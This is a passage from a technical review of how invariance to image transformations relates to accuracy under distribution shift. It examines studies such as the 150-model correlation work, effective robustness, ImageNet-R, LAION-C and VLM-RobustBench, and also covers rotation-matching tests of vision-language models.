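a weighted average of the error rate in which errors near the start of the range count most.

Schiff and colleagues tested the competition's 550 networks on blends of two training pictures. The best single version of the Gi-score averaged 21.41 over the eight tasks, against 21.43 for the winning entry and 17.48 for accuracy at one blending strength. Combining the Gi-score with that single accuracy gave 23.62. They tried many versions and combinations, so the combination's 2-point lead over the winning entry is weak evidence that it would also win on new networks. There is stronger evidence that using the whole curve of accuracy across blending strengths predicts better than using accuracy at one strength.

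Blending pictures is not a nuisance transformation in the usual sense, so they also trained their own networks and tested rotation, horizontal shifts, vertical shifts and colour changes. The Gi-score predicted the gap better than average accuracy or accuracy on randomly altered training pictures in 14 of 16 comparisons. But the test pictures were randomly altered too, so the experiment shows that accuracy on altered training pictures helps to predict accuracy on altered test pictures, which is much easier to predict than accuracy on ordinary ones. The groups also mixed networks trained with different amounts of augmentation, so the score may partly reflect those differences.

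The weighting is odd for rotation as well. On house numbers, rotations ranged from −90 to 90 degrees, so errors at −90 degrees count most and errors at 90 degrees don't count at all. For a network that handles both directions equally well, the Gi-score is the average error rate. Any advantage it has over average accuracy must therefore come from differences in how networks handle clockwise and anticlockwise turns.

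### The 150-model correlation study

*On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* provides the broadest evidence that invariance and accuracy are correlated. Deng, Gould and Zheng ran 150 ImageNet classifiers from a public library on eight test sets. Of the classifiers, 100 were trained on ImageNet alone, 15 also used unlabelled pictures, and 35 were first trained on much larger collections. The test sets were the ordinary validation set, three versions of ImageNetV2 (new photographs collected by the same procedure), sketches, artistic renditions, heavily blurred pictures, and ImageNet-A, which consists of unedited photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

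For each test set, they calculated effective invariance under quarter-turn rotations and under greyscale conversion. This score is high only when the classifier confidently predicts the same class for an image and its transformed version. They then correlated the score with accuracy on the same test set.

| Transformation | Models and test sets | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
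| Rotation | 150 models, main ImageNet comparison | above 0.915 | above 0.875 |
| Greyscale | 150 models, three ImageNet sets | above 0.840 | above 0.820 |
| Both | 150 models, ImageNet-A and blurred pictures | above 0.880 | 0.703 to 0.858 |
| Rotation | 90 models, CIFAR-10 and two related sets | above 0.90 | above 0.90 |
| Greyscale | 90 models, CIFAR-10 and two related sets | above 0.830 | above 0.830 |

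How well invariance predicts accuracy depends on the score used. Jensen–Shannon divergence had a strong correlation of −0.861 with accuracy on the ordinary validation set, negative as expected because a low divergence means high invariance. On three shifted sets, its correlations were −0.173, 0.131 and −0.297. Effective invariance had correlations between 0.910 and 0.929 on all four sets. Deng and colleagues suggest that a network's probabilities are often nearly flat on hard pictures, and that the divergence tends to miss a change in the predicted class in such cases.

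A correlation above 0.9 is less useful for choosing between similar networks than it sounds. If the score and accuracy both follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.93, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models is more accurate about 88% of the time. If the two models' accuracies differ by only a fifth of a standard deviation, the figure falls to about 64%. The 150 models range from small, old networks to very large ones, and much of the correlation comes from that range.

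The study also calculated invariance on each new test set's own pictures. It therefore supports collecting new, unlabelled photographs, rotating them and ranking models by their invariance. It doesn't show that invariance on a familiar test set predicts accuracy on a different one, which is how many people would like to use a transformed test set.

### Confidence and clean accuracy as confounds

Effective invariance can correlate with accuracy even when it gives no information about invariance, because it includes confidence, which is itself related to accuracy. Suppose the transformation leaves every image unchanged. Both predictions are then identical, and effective invariance equals the network's average confidence. In a well-calibrated network, one that is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, average confidence equals accuracy. Three such networks with accuracies of 60%, 75%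 and 90% would have effective invariances of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, a perfect correlation.

Deng and colleagues tested whether confidence explains the result by correlating accuracy with average confidence alone and with prediction agreement alone. On the ordinary validation set, all the scores they compared tracked accuracy. On the shifted sets, confidence alone did not correlate strongly with accuracy, and agreement alone did somewhat worse than effective invariance. So confidence can't explain the whole result, though it seems to account for part of effective invariance's advantage over agreement alone. On ordinary test images, where confidence alone already tracks accuracy, there is a much weaker case that the score's predictive power comes from invariance itself.

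Clean accuracy is a harder confound to remove. A network that recognises more objects will usually recognise more of them upright, rotated and in new photographs. Agreement must also rise with accuracy, because correct predictions for the same object always match, while wrong ones often differ. A tester who has a labelled validation set already knows the clean accuracies, so the invariance score is useful only if it adds predictive information beyond them. Deng and colleagues don't report correlations with clean accuracy held fixed.

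### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) controlled for clean accuracy in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings, including synthetic changes such as noise, blur and greyscale, and unedited pictures from new photograph collections and videos. For ordinary networks, accuracy on the validation set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 to two decimal places).

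They therefore count a network as robust only if it beats this trend. Let acc₁(f) be the accuracy of network f on the standard test set and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted one. Its effective robustness is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where β(x) is the shifted accuracy that one would expect from an ordinary network with standard accuracy x. They obtain β by fitting a straight line to 78 ordinary networks after converting each accuracy p to log(p / (1 − p)). If ordinary networks with 80% standard accuracy typically score 68% on new photographs, a network that scores 80% and 71% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

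A network can beat the trend and still be less accurate on shifted data than it was before, if its clean accuracy has fallen. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, τ = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), where f′ is the network after a change to its training and f is the network before it. On one set of video frames, networks trained against adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

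Robustness to synthetic changes poorly predicted robustness on natural test sets. Excluding the ordinary networks, average accuracy on corrupted pictures had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and −0.01 with effective robustness on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in varied scenes. The correlations were higher for two sets of video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52. Greyscale allows the closest comparison with the 150-model study by Deng and colleagues. Effective robustness to greyscale had correlations between −0.06 and 0.30 with effective robustness on the seven natural test sets, far below the correlations of at least 0.84 in that study.

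Invariance to one transformation can help little on other test sets. A network trained on images with altered saturation lost 1% of its accuracy when the saturation of the test images changed, while a baseline network lost 12%. On video frames, which vary in colour among many other things, the two lost 18% and 19%. Results for rotation are no more encouraging. Four ResNet-18 networks trained on random or worst-case rotations had an effective robustness on ImageNetV2 between −0.05 and 0.73 points, compared with 0.46 for an ordinary ResNet-18.

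The testbed also contains several sizes of the EfficientNet network with and without AutoAugment. Each pair of figures below gives the result without AutoAugment first.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted pictures | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B1 | 77.91%, 78.72% | 47.07%, 51.19% | −0.24, −0.07 |
| B2 | 78.89%, 79.78% | 50.05%, 53.50% | −0.39, 0.17 |
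| B3 | 80.21%, 81.05% | 53.31%, 55.50% | −0.48, 0.17 |
| B4 | 82.23%, 82.55% | 57.20%, 59.59% | −0.64, 0.17 |
| B5 | 83.11%, 83.63% | 60.28%, 62.30% | 0.17, 0.25 |

AutoAugment raised accuracy on corrupted pictures by 2.8 points on average, partly because clean accuracy also rose. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose in all five cases, but by an average of only 0.45 points. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 pictures, so a difference of half a point in one case could easily be chance, but a rise in all five suggests a small real effect. Taori and colleagues also class the AutoAugment networks as ordinary, so these networks help set the trend they are measured against.

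Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only change that helped on several natural test sets, and it did not always work. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the accuracy loss from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

### Cases where augmentation gains carried over

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues disputed the conclusion that synthetic augmentation does little for natural images. They built ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 images of paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, whereas ImageNet was meant to contain only photographs. They compared training methods on the same network, ResNet-50.

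| Training | Error on photographs | Error on renditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Ten times more labelled data | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |

DeepAugment passes each training picture through another network with randomly distorted weights and signals. Together with AugMix, it reduced the error on renditions by 10.7 points while the error on photographs hardly changed, so a difference in clean accuracy can't explain the gain. The methods that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from the web.

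But augmentation did almost nothing for some natural shifts in the same study. A ResNet-50 trained to classify shopfronts in North America had an error rate of 27.2% there and 56.7% in France. AugMix lowered these to 26.6% and 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised both. On clothing photographs with changes in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment was hidden, the gains were about what you would expect from better performance on the ordinary test set.

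The dispute is partly about which natural images to use. Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their own testbed and confirmed the result. The ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on renditions but −0.08 on ImageNetV2. Hendrycks and colleagues think diverse augmentation makes networks rely less on texture. This would help them recognize a cartoon dog, which has the shape of a dog but no fur, but not a French shopfront, which has a different design from those in the training images. A transformed test set is therefore more likely to predict performance on a natural shift that changes texture or image quality than on one that changes the objects themselves.

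These results conflict with the 150-model correlations for a different reason, which is that the two comparisons hold different things fixed. Suppose four networks have clean accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, agreement of 62%, 72%, 82% and 92%, and accuracies on new photographs of 48%, 58%, 68% and 78%. Suppose also that a second version of each is trained with an augmentation that raises agreement by 3 points and leaves both accuracies unchanged. Across all eight networks, the correlation between agreement and accuracy on new photographs is 0.99. Yet when two of the networks have the same clean accuracy, the one with higher agreement does no better on new photographs.

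Both findings can therefore hold for the same models. When no labels are available, it is reasonable to use the invariance score to choose among very different networks. But if a change in training raises a network's invariance and leaves its clean accuracy unchanged, there is little reason to expect better results on new photographs, unless they differ from the old ones in a way that resembles the augmentation. Deng and colleagues' own comparison fits this. Fourteen ResNet-50 networks trained with methods such as AutoAugment and PixMix followed the general trend on the validation set and on renditions, but departed from it on ImageNet-A. Three others trained on more data followed the trend on all three datasets.

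### Estimating accuracy on an unlabelled dataset

To estimate a network's accuracy on an unlabelled dataset, a tester could run the same network on several labelled datasets, plot its accuracy against its invariance score, and fit a line. The tester would then calculate the network's score on the unlabelled dataset and read the estimated accuracy off the line.

Deng and colleagues compared each network's effective invariance with its accuracy across the altered test sets in ImageNet-C. For both rotation and greyscale, the correlations exceeded 0.93 for a ResNet-152, a vision transformer and a DenseNet-121, and 0.90 for three other networks. Clean accuracy can't confound these correlations because each one is calculated within a single network.

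Still, every dataset in the experiment contains the same validation photographs with different synthetic damage. The objects, backgrounds and mix of classes never change, though all of them might in a new collection. Accuracy estimates can also be imprecise even when the correlation is high. If accuracy varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 20 points, a correlation of 0.93 leaves a typical error of about 7 points.

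The method can fail on ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. That network's accuracy on them is therefore close to zero, but its predictions may still be stable and confident on many of them. A line fitted to ImageNet-C would then give an estimate that is far too high. Few real collections are this extreme, but any group of pictures that a network consistently mistakes for something else would have the same effect on a smaller scale.

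### Judging a single prediction

Agreement can also serve as a warning about one picture. The user transforms the picture, runs the classifier on each copy, and distrusts the original answer if the copies get different ones. Let A be the classifier's accuracy, s the share of its right answers that survive the transformation, and w the share of its wrong answers that survive. The chance that a stable answer is right is

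sA / (sA + w(1 − A)).

This is higher than A only if s is greater than w, that is, if right answers are more stable than wrong ones.

Changed answers help find mistakes in one of the two invented models used earlier to compare accuracy drop with agreement, but not in the other. Each model classified 900 of 1,000 original pictures correctly. Model B kept 770 of its right answers and at most 20 of its wrong ones, so at least 97% of its stable answers were right, compared with 57% to 62% of those that changed. Sending the changed answers to a person would catch most of its mistakes. Model A kept 850 right answers and all 100 wrong ones, so only 89% of its stable answers were right. Sending its changed answers to a person would catch no mistakes, because all 50 had been right originally. Model A has the higher agreement overall, and only a labelled sample would reveal that this agreement is useless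 for finding mistakes.

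## Testing models whose training images are unknown

A tester can't fill in the grid of training recipes and test operations for a finished model trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures, because nobody knows which alterations those pictures already include. Even when the collection is public, as with LAION, a family of open datasets of pictures and captions, no one has looked through it all. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) traces LAION's pictures to web pages that Common Crawl, a web archive, gathered between 2014 and 2021. Such pages contain tilted snapshots, heavy colour filters, old scans and badly compressed copies.

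If a model trained on unknown images classifies rotated pictures well, the tester can't tell whether it learned a general rule or saw many rotated pictures during training.

### The case against ImageNet-C

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, apply this reasoning to ImageNet-C. Blur and noise were unfamiliar to networks trained only on ImageNet, so doing well on them was a sign of generalisation. Models trained on web pictures have probably met both. The evidence is of three kinds:

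- When Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, they easily found similar pictures.
- Models found ImageNet-C much easier than a set of deliberately strange distortions.
- The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of two collections' features, was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and the strange distortions.

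The FID result is weaker evidence than it looks. Mintun and colleagues found that a distance between averages predicts robustness poorly, because a few relevant training examples can be enough to make a model robust. If 0.01% of a collection of 400 million pictures were relevant, that would be 40,000 pictures, but they would barely affect the FID.

There is also evidence that exposure doesn't fully explain a model's accuracy. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions, does unusually well on test sets designed to be unfamiliar to ImageNet networks. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed the training pictures that were more similar to those test sets than ImageNet's own pictures are. Models trained on the rest lost little accuracy. However, removing the closest matches to a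 picture of a tilted dog may leave many pictures of other tilted objects in the training set.

### LAION-C's six distortions

Li and colleagues built LAION-C from distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web. Each has five intensity levels.

| Distortion | Effect | Mildest to strongest setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with a patch of another picture of similar colour | 4 × 4 to 28 × 28 tiles |
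| Glitched | shifts regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 to 20 regions |
| Vertical Lines | redraws the picture as short coloured strokes | 224 to 60 columns |
| Geometric Shapes | covers the picture with circles, squares and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | pastes on small patches of other pictures | 100 to 1,200 patches |
| Luminance Checkerboard | changes the brightness of grid cells in a checkerboard pattern | changes of 50 to as much as 255 |

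They started with a larger pool, dropped distortions that models handled easily, and kept ones that also test a particular visual skill, such as recognising a partly hidden object. They then set the strongest level so that either people or a standard vision transformer fell to chance. This makes a good test, but it weakens the second piece of evidence above. When distortions are chosen partly because models fail on them, low scores can't independently show that the distortions are new. Photomosaics and glitch art are also established styles with plenty of examples online.

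The pictures come from the ImageNet validation set, grouped into 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair. Applying six distortions at five levels each to 273 pictures per class gives 131,040 altered pictures. Li and colleagues tested 58 image models on all of them. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, on a sample of 48,000.

Nineteen people classified 600 pictures each in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels. The last two columns are for ViT-H, a large vision transformer, before and after extra training on 336,000 ImageNet pictures with the same distortions.

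| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best image model | ViT-H | ViT-H after practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |
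| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% |

Overall, the best model, a large vision transformer called EVA, scored 67.5%. The best people scored 55.2%, GPT-4o 54.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2% and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet 19.9%. Chance accuracy is 6.25%. The human figure seems to combine different people's scores, since each observer saw only two of the six distortions.

Extra training raised accuracy on every distortion, so the altered images still contained enough information to classify many more of them correctly. The improvement also shows how quickly LAION-C would stop being a useful test if developers trained on it. The exact gains on Geometric Shapes and Stickers are uncertain, because a breakdown by level puts ViT-H's average accuracy before the extra training at about 12% and 45%, respectively, far from the averages in the table.

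Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform people on unfamiliar distortions. The result for Stickers is harder to interpret because the patches hide about 66% of the object at the mildest level and 92% at the strongest, and Li and colleagues suspect that models use what remains of the background. For example, a model could keep answering "boat" correctly because water is visible, without recognising the boat.

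Stickers may not be entirely new to the winning models either. EVA and another family, BEiT, learn by filling in hidden patches of pictures, which is good practice for recognizing images partly covered by stickers. The four such models in the published results scored between 34.6% and 53.4% on Stickers, and no other image model listed there exceeded 24.6%. So a distortion that is rare on the web can still resemble something in the training method.

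### Whether the argument covers AutoAugment

The argument about ImageNet-C probably extends to most of AutoAugment's operations. AutoAugment's ImageNet policy consists mostly of changes to colour, tone and sharpness, and people often brighten photographs, sharpen them and increase their contrast before posting them. Tilted horizons are also common. Solarize and Posterize are less common, though both are long-established effects in editing software. Some combinations and extreme settings must be rare. Developers may also have used AutoAugment or something similar during training, in which case the training images would certainly have included such transformations.

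No study seems to have searched a web-scale dataset for images that resemble AutoAugment's output, so any estimate of the overlap is a guess. A low score is easier to interpret than a high one, provided the transformed images still match their labels, because it reveals a weakness whether or not the model was trained on images transformed the same way.

### Models that answer questions about pictures

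A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and produces a text answer. It usually has an image encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language decoder, which generates the answer from those numbers and the question.

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 openly available models, nine of them in the main comparison. They used 42 alterations at three severities each and seven that are either on or off, for a total of 133 configurations. Many of these alterations also appear in AutoAugment, including rotation, shear, Solarize, Posterize and Equalize.

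The 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench are mostly about things visible in the picture, while the 532 from MMMU-Pro require specialist knowledge and reasoning. The table shows the average accuracy drop, in percentage points, for the seven on-or-off alterations.

| Alteration | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoContrast | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.2 | 0.0 |
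| Equalize | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Invert | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |

On MMBench, the vertical flip did more damage than any of the 42 other alterations at their highest severity except enlargement, elastic distortion and zoom blur. By contrast, severe JPEG compression lowered the Qwen models' scores by 0.3 points, and rotation by up to 30 degrees, AutoAugment's maximum, was not among the five most harmful alterations for any of the nine models. This is roughly what we would expect if exposure during training mattered, because the web has many compressed and slightly tilted pictures but few upside-down ones. The study doesn't test that explanation.

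Severity predicted difficulty poorly. Mild glass blur, which scrambles pixels locally, lowered MMBench scores by 8.1 points, and stronger settings tended to lower them less. Increasing the magnitude of such an operation would therefore make the test easier.

### Visual gain

A model can seem invariant because it hardly uses the picture. If its answers depend only on the wording of the question, altering the picture cannot change them. Such a model resembles the program that always returns "dog", except that its accuracy may be well above chance.

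To detect this, Saxena and colleagues also ran every model without pictures. They define

visual gain = accuracy with the original pictures − accuracy with no pictures

relative corruption error = accuracy drop / visual gain.

Average visual gain was 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Qwen3-VL-4B, one of the smaller models, scored 31.5% on MMMU-Pro with the pictures and 24.4% without them, so very little of its accuracy depended on seeing them. Its average accuracy over the 133 configurations was about half a point higher than on the original pictures.

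Dividing the accuracy drop by visual gain reverses the comparison between the benchmarks. The vertical flip removes about 22% of the benefit of having a picture on MMBench (10.3 / 46.7) and about 35% on MMMU-Pro (4.2 / 11.9). Counting changed answers also makes MMMU-Pro look less stable than its accuracy drop suggests, and closer to MMBench. On MMMU-Pro, the flip turned 8.3% of answers from right to wrong and 4.1% from wrong to right, so at least 12.4% changed. On MMBench, the figures were 12.4% and 2.0%, so at least 14.4% changed.

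A more accurate model can therefore look more fragile. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2% on MMMU-Pro when it answered directly and lost about 0.5 points on average from the alterations. A version that reasons at length before answering scored 50.0% and lost 3.8 points. It had more correct answers to lose, and it may also have relied more on the pictures.

### Flips that change the answer to a question

Flipping an image horizontally doesn't change whether it shows a dog, but it does change the answer to "Is the cup to the left of the plate?" A vertical flip changes the answers to questions about what is above or below, and either flip can make printed words hard to read. Inverting the colours changes the answer to "What colour is the car?"

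Saxena and colleagues kept every question and its official answer the same, and they don't report checking whether the answers were still right for the transformed pictures. A model that interpreted a flipped picture perfectly would be marked wrong on every question whose answer had changed. The models' average accuracy on the original MMBench pictures was about 88%. The share of questions whose right answer changed under a vertical flip is unknown, but a share of 12% could account for the whole drop (0.12 × 88 = 10.6 points).

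Questions about colour probably don't explain all of the drop in scores under Invert. Swapping the colour channels also recolours objects and lowered scores by only 3.2 points, although it leaves black, white and grey unchanged. A tester could settle this by having people answer the questions from the altered pictures, then rescoring the models with the corrected answers.

### Recognising an object and matching two pictures

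"Does the model cope with rotation?" can refer to several tasks that need different information.

| Task | What the model must keep | What it can ignore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the object in a rotated picture | the class, such as "dog" | the angle, and which dog it is |
| Decide whether two pictures match up to rotation | the details of that particular picture | the angle |
| Say how the picture was altered | the angle or other alteration | the object |

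*On the Limitations of Vision-Language Models in Understanding Image Transforms* (2025) tests whether a model can match an altered picture to a description of the alteration, which is different from testing whether a classifier's answer is invariant. It adds the description to the picture's caption and checks whether the altered picture matches the new caption better than the original picture does. A version of CLIP passed in 42.8% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing. A low score on this test is not evidence against invariance, because a perfectly invariant encoder would give both pictures the same features, so neither could match better and the encoder would score 0%.

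Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, tested whether models could recognize a transformed copy of a picture. They showed models a picture with a rotated copy of either that picture or a different one, and asked, "If I rotate the first image, can I get the second image?" To test scale, they shrank the second picture to between 10% and 90% of its size. The pictures included characters from the Times New Roman typeface, English handwriting, and Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them obscure. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

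| Characters | Rotation, GPT-5.2 | Rotation, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scale, GPT-5.2 | Scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Times New Roman | 74.3% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Handwritten English | 67.8% | 68.3% | 98.1% | 96.6% |
| Omniglot | 75.6% | 76.9% | 79.7% | 82.6% |

Both models have successors, which may do better. Nine people made no mistakes on a sample of 60 rotation pairs, including pairs from unfamiliar scripts, and averaged less than 3 seconds per pair.

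Qiu and colleagues conclude that models rely on familiar content instead of geometry. The scale results fit this conclusion well, since accuracy is almost perfect on English letters and much lower on Omniglot. The rotation results fit it less well. Both models did worst on English handwriting, and GPT-5.2 did slightly better on Omniglot than on print.

With the same rotations of 10 to 90 degrees, GPT-5.2 scored 98.9% on photographs and 95.6% on sketches of the same kinds of object. Gemini scored 94.7% on the photographs and 90.3% on the sketches. These results also fit the conclusion, but photographs differ in colour and background as well as content, so a model can match them using very little geometric information.

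Some of the failures come from a bias toward answering "no". Qwen3-VL-8B accepted only 0.2% of the true pairs in Times New Roman. When Qiu and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, choose between two statements instead of answering yes or no, its accuracy on print rose from 52.6% to 90.5%. On Omniglot, the same change raised accuracy only from 52.0% to 65.3%, and the model accepted 61% of the false pairs. Changing the wording shifted Gemini's accuracy by less than 4 points, so its errors are better evidence of real difficulty with the task.

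Models were far better at naming the objects than at matching the photographs. Qwen3-VL-8B named the object in every photograph but scored 50.3% on matching, while GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect at both. The gap shows that matching is a separate skill. The naming scores are weak evidence that the models recognise rotated objects, because the test showed each rotated picture together with its upright original, and a model could name the object from the upright one.

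### What the encoder keeps and the decoder misses

Qiu and colleagues examined the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B separately to find where the matching fails. They trained a linear classifier on the encoder's features for Omniglot characters and their rotated copies to predict which of nine angles separated each pair. It was right 83.3% of the time on scripts it hadn't trained on, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The complete model scored 50.7% on Omniglot matching. The encoder's features therefore contain information about rotation that the model's answers don't reflect.

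Qiu and colleagues describe the encoder as retaining invariance. The angle test suggests that it is closer to equivariant, because exactly invariant features would be the same at every angle and would give the classifier no information about the angle. The classifier's task was also easier than the model's, since it received only true pairs and never had to reject a false one.

They then kept the encoder fixed and trained the decoder on 3,729 sketches with plain descriptions such as "The image shows a sketch of a dog." The training included no examples of the rotation task. Accuracy on matching new sketches rose from 56.4% to 90.8%, so the fixed encoder must already have supplied enough information for most of the right answers.

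It is less clear that the decoder had lacked the geometry. The model rejected every false pair of sketches both before and after the extra training, while the share of true pairs it accepted rose from 12.7% to 81.5%. Extra training could have caused that rise simply by making the model more likely to answer "yes". In a separate test with no rotation, the original model accepted only 7% of pairs of identical photographs as the same.
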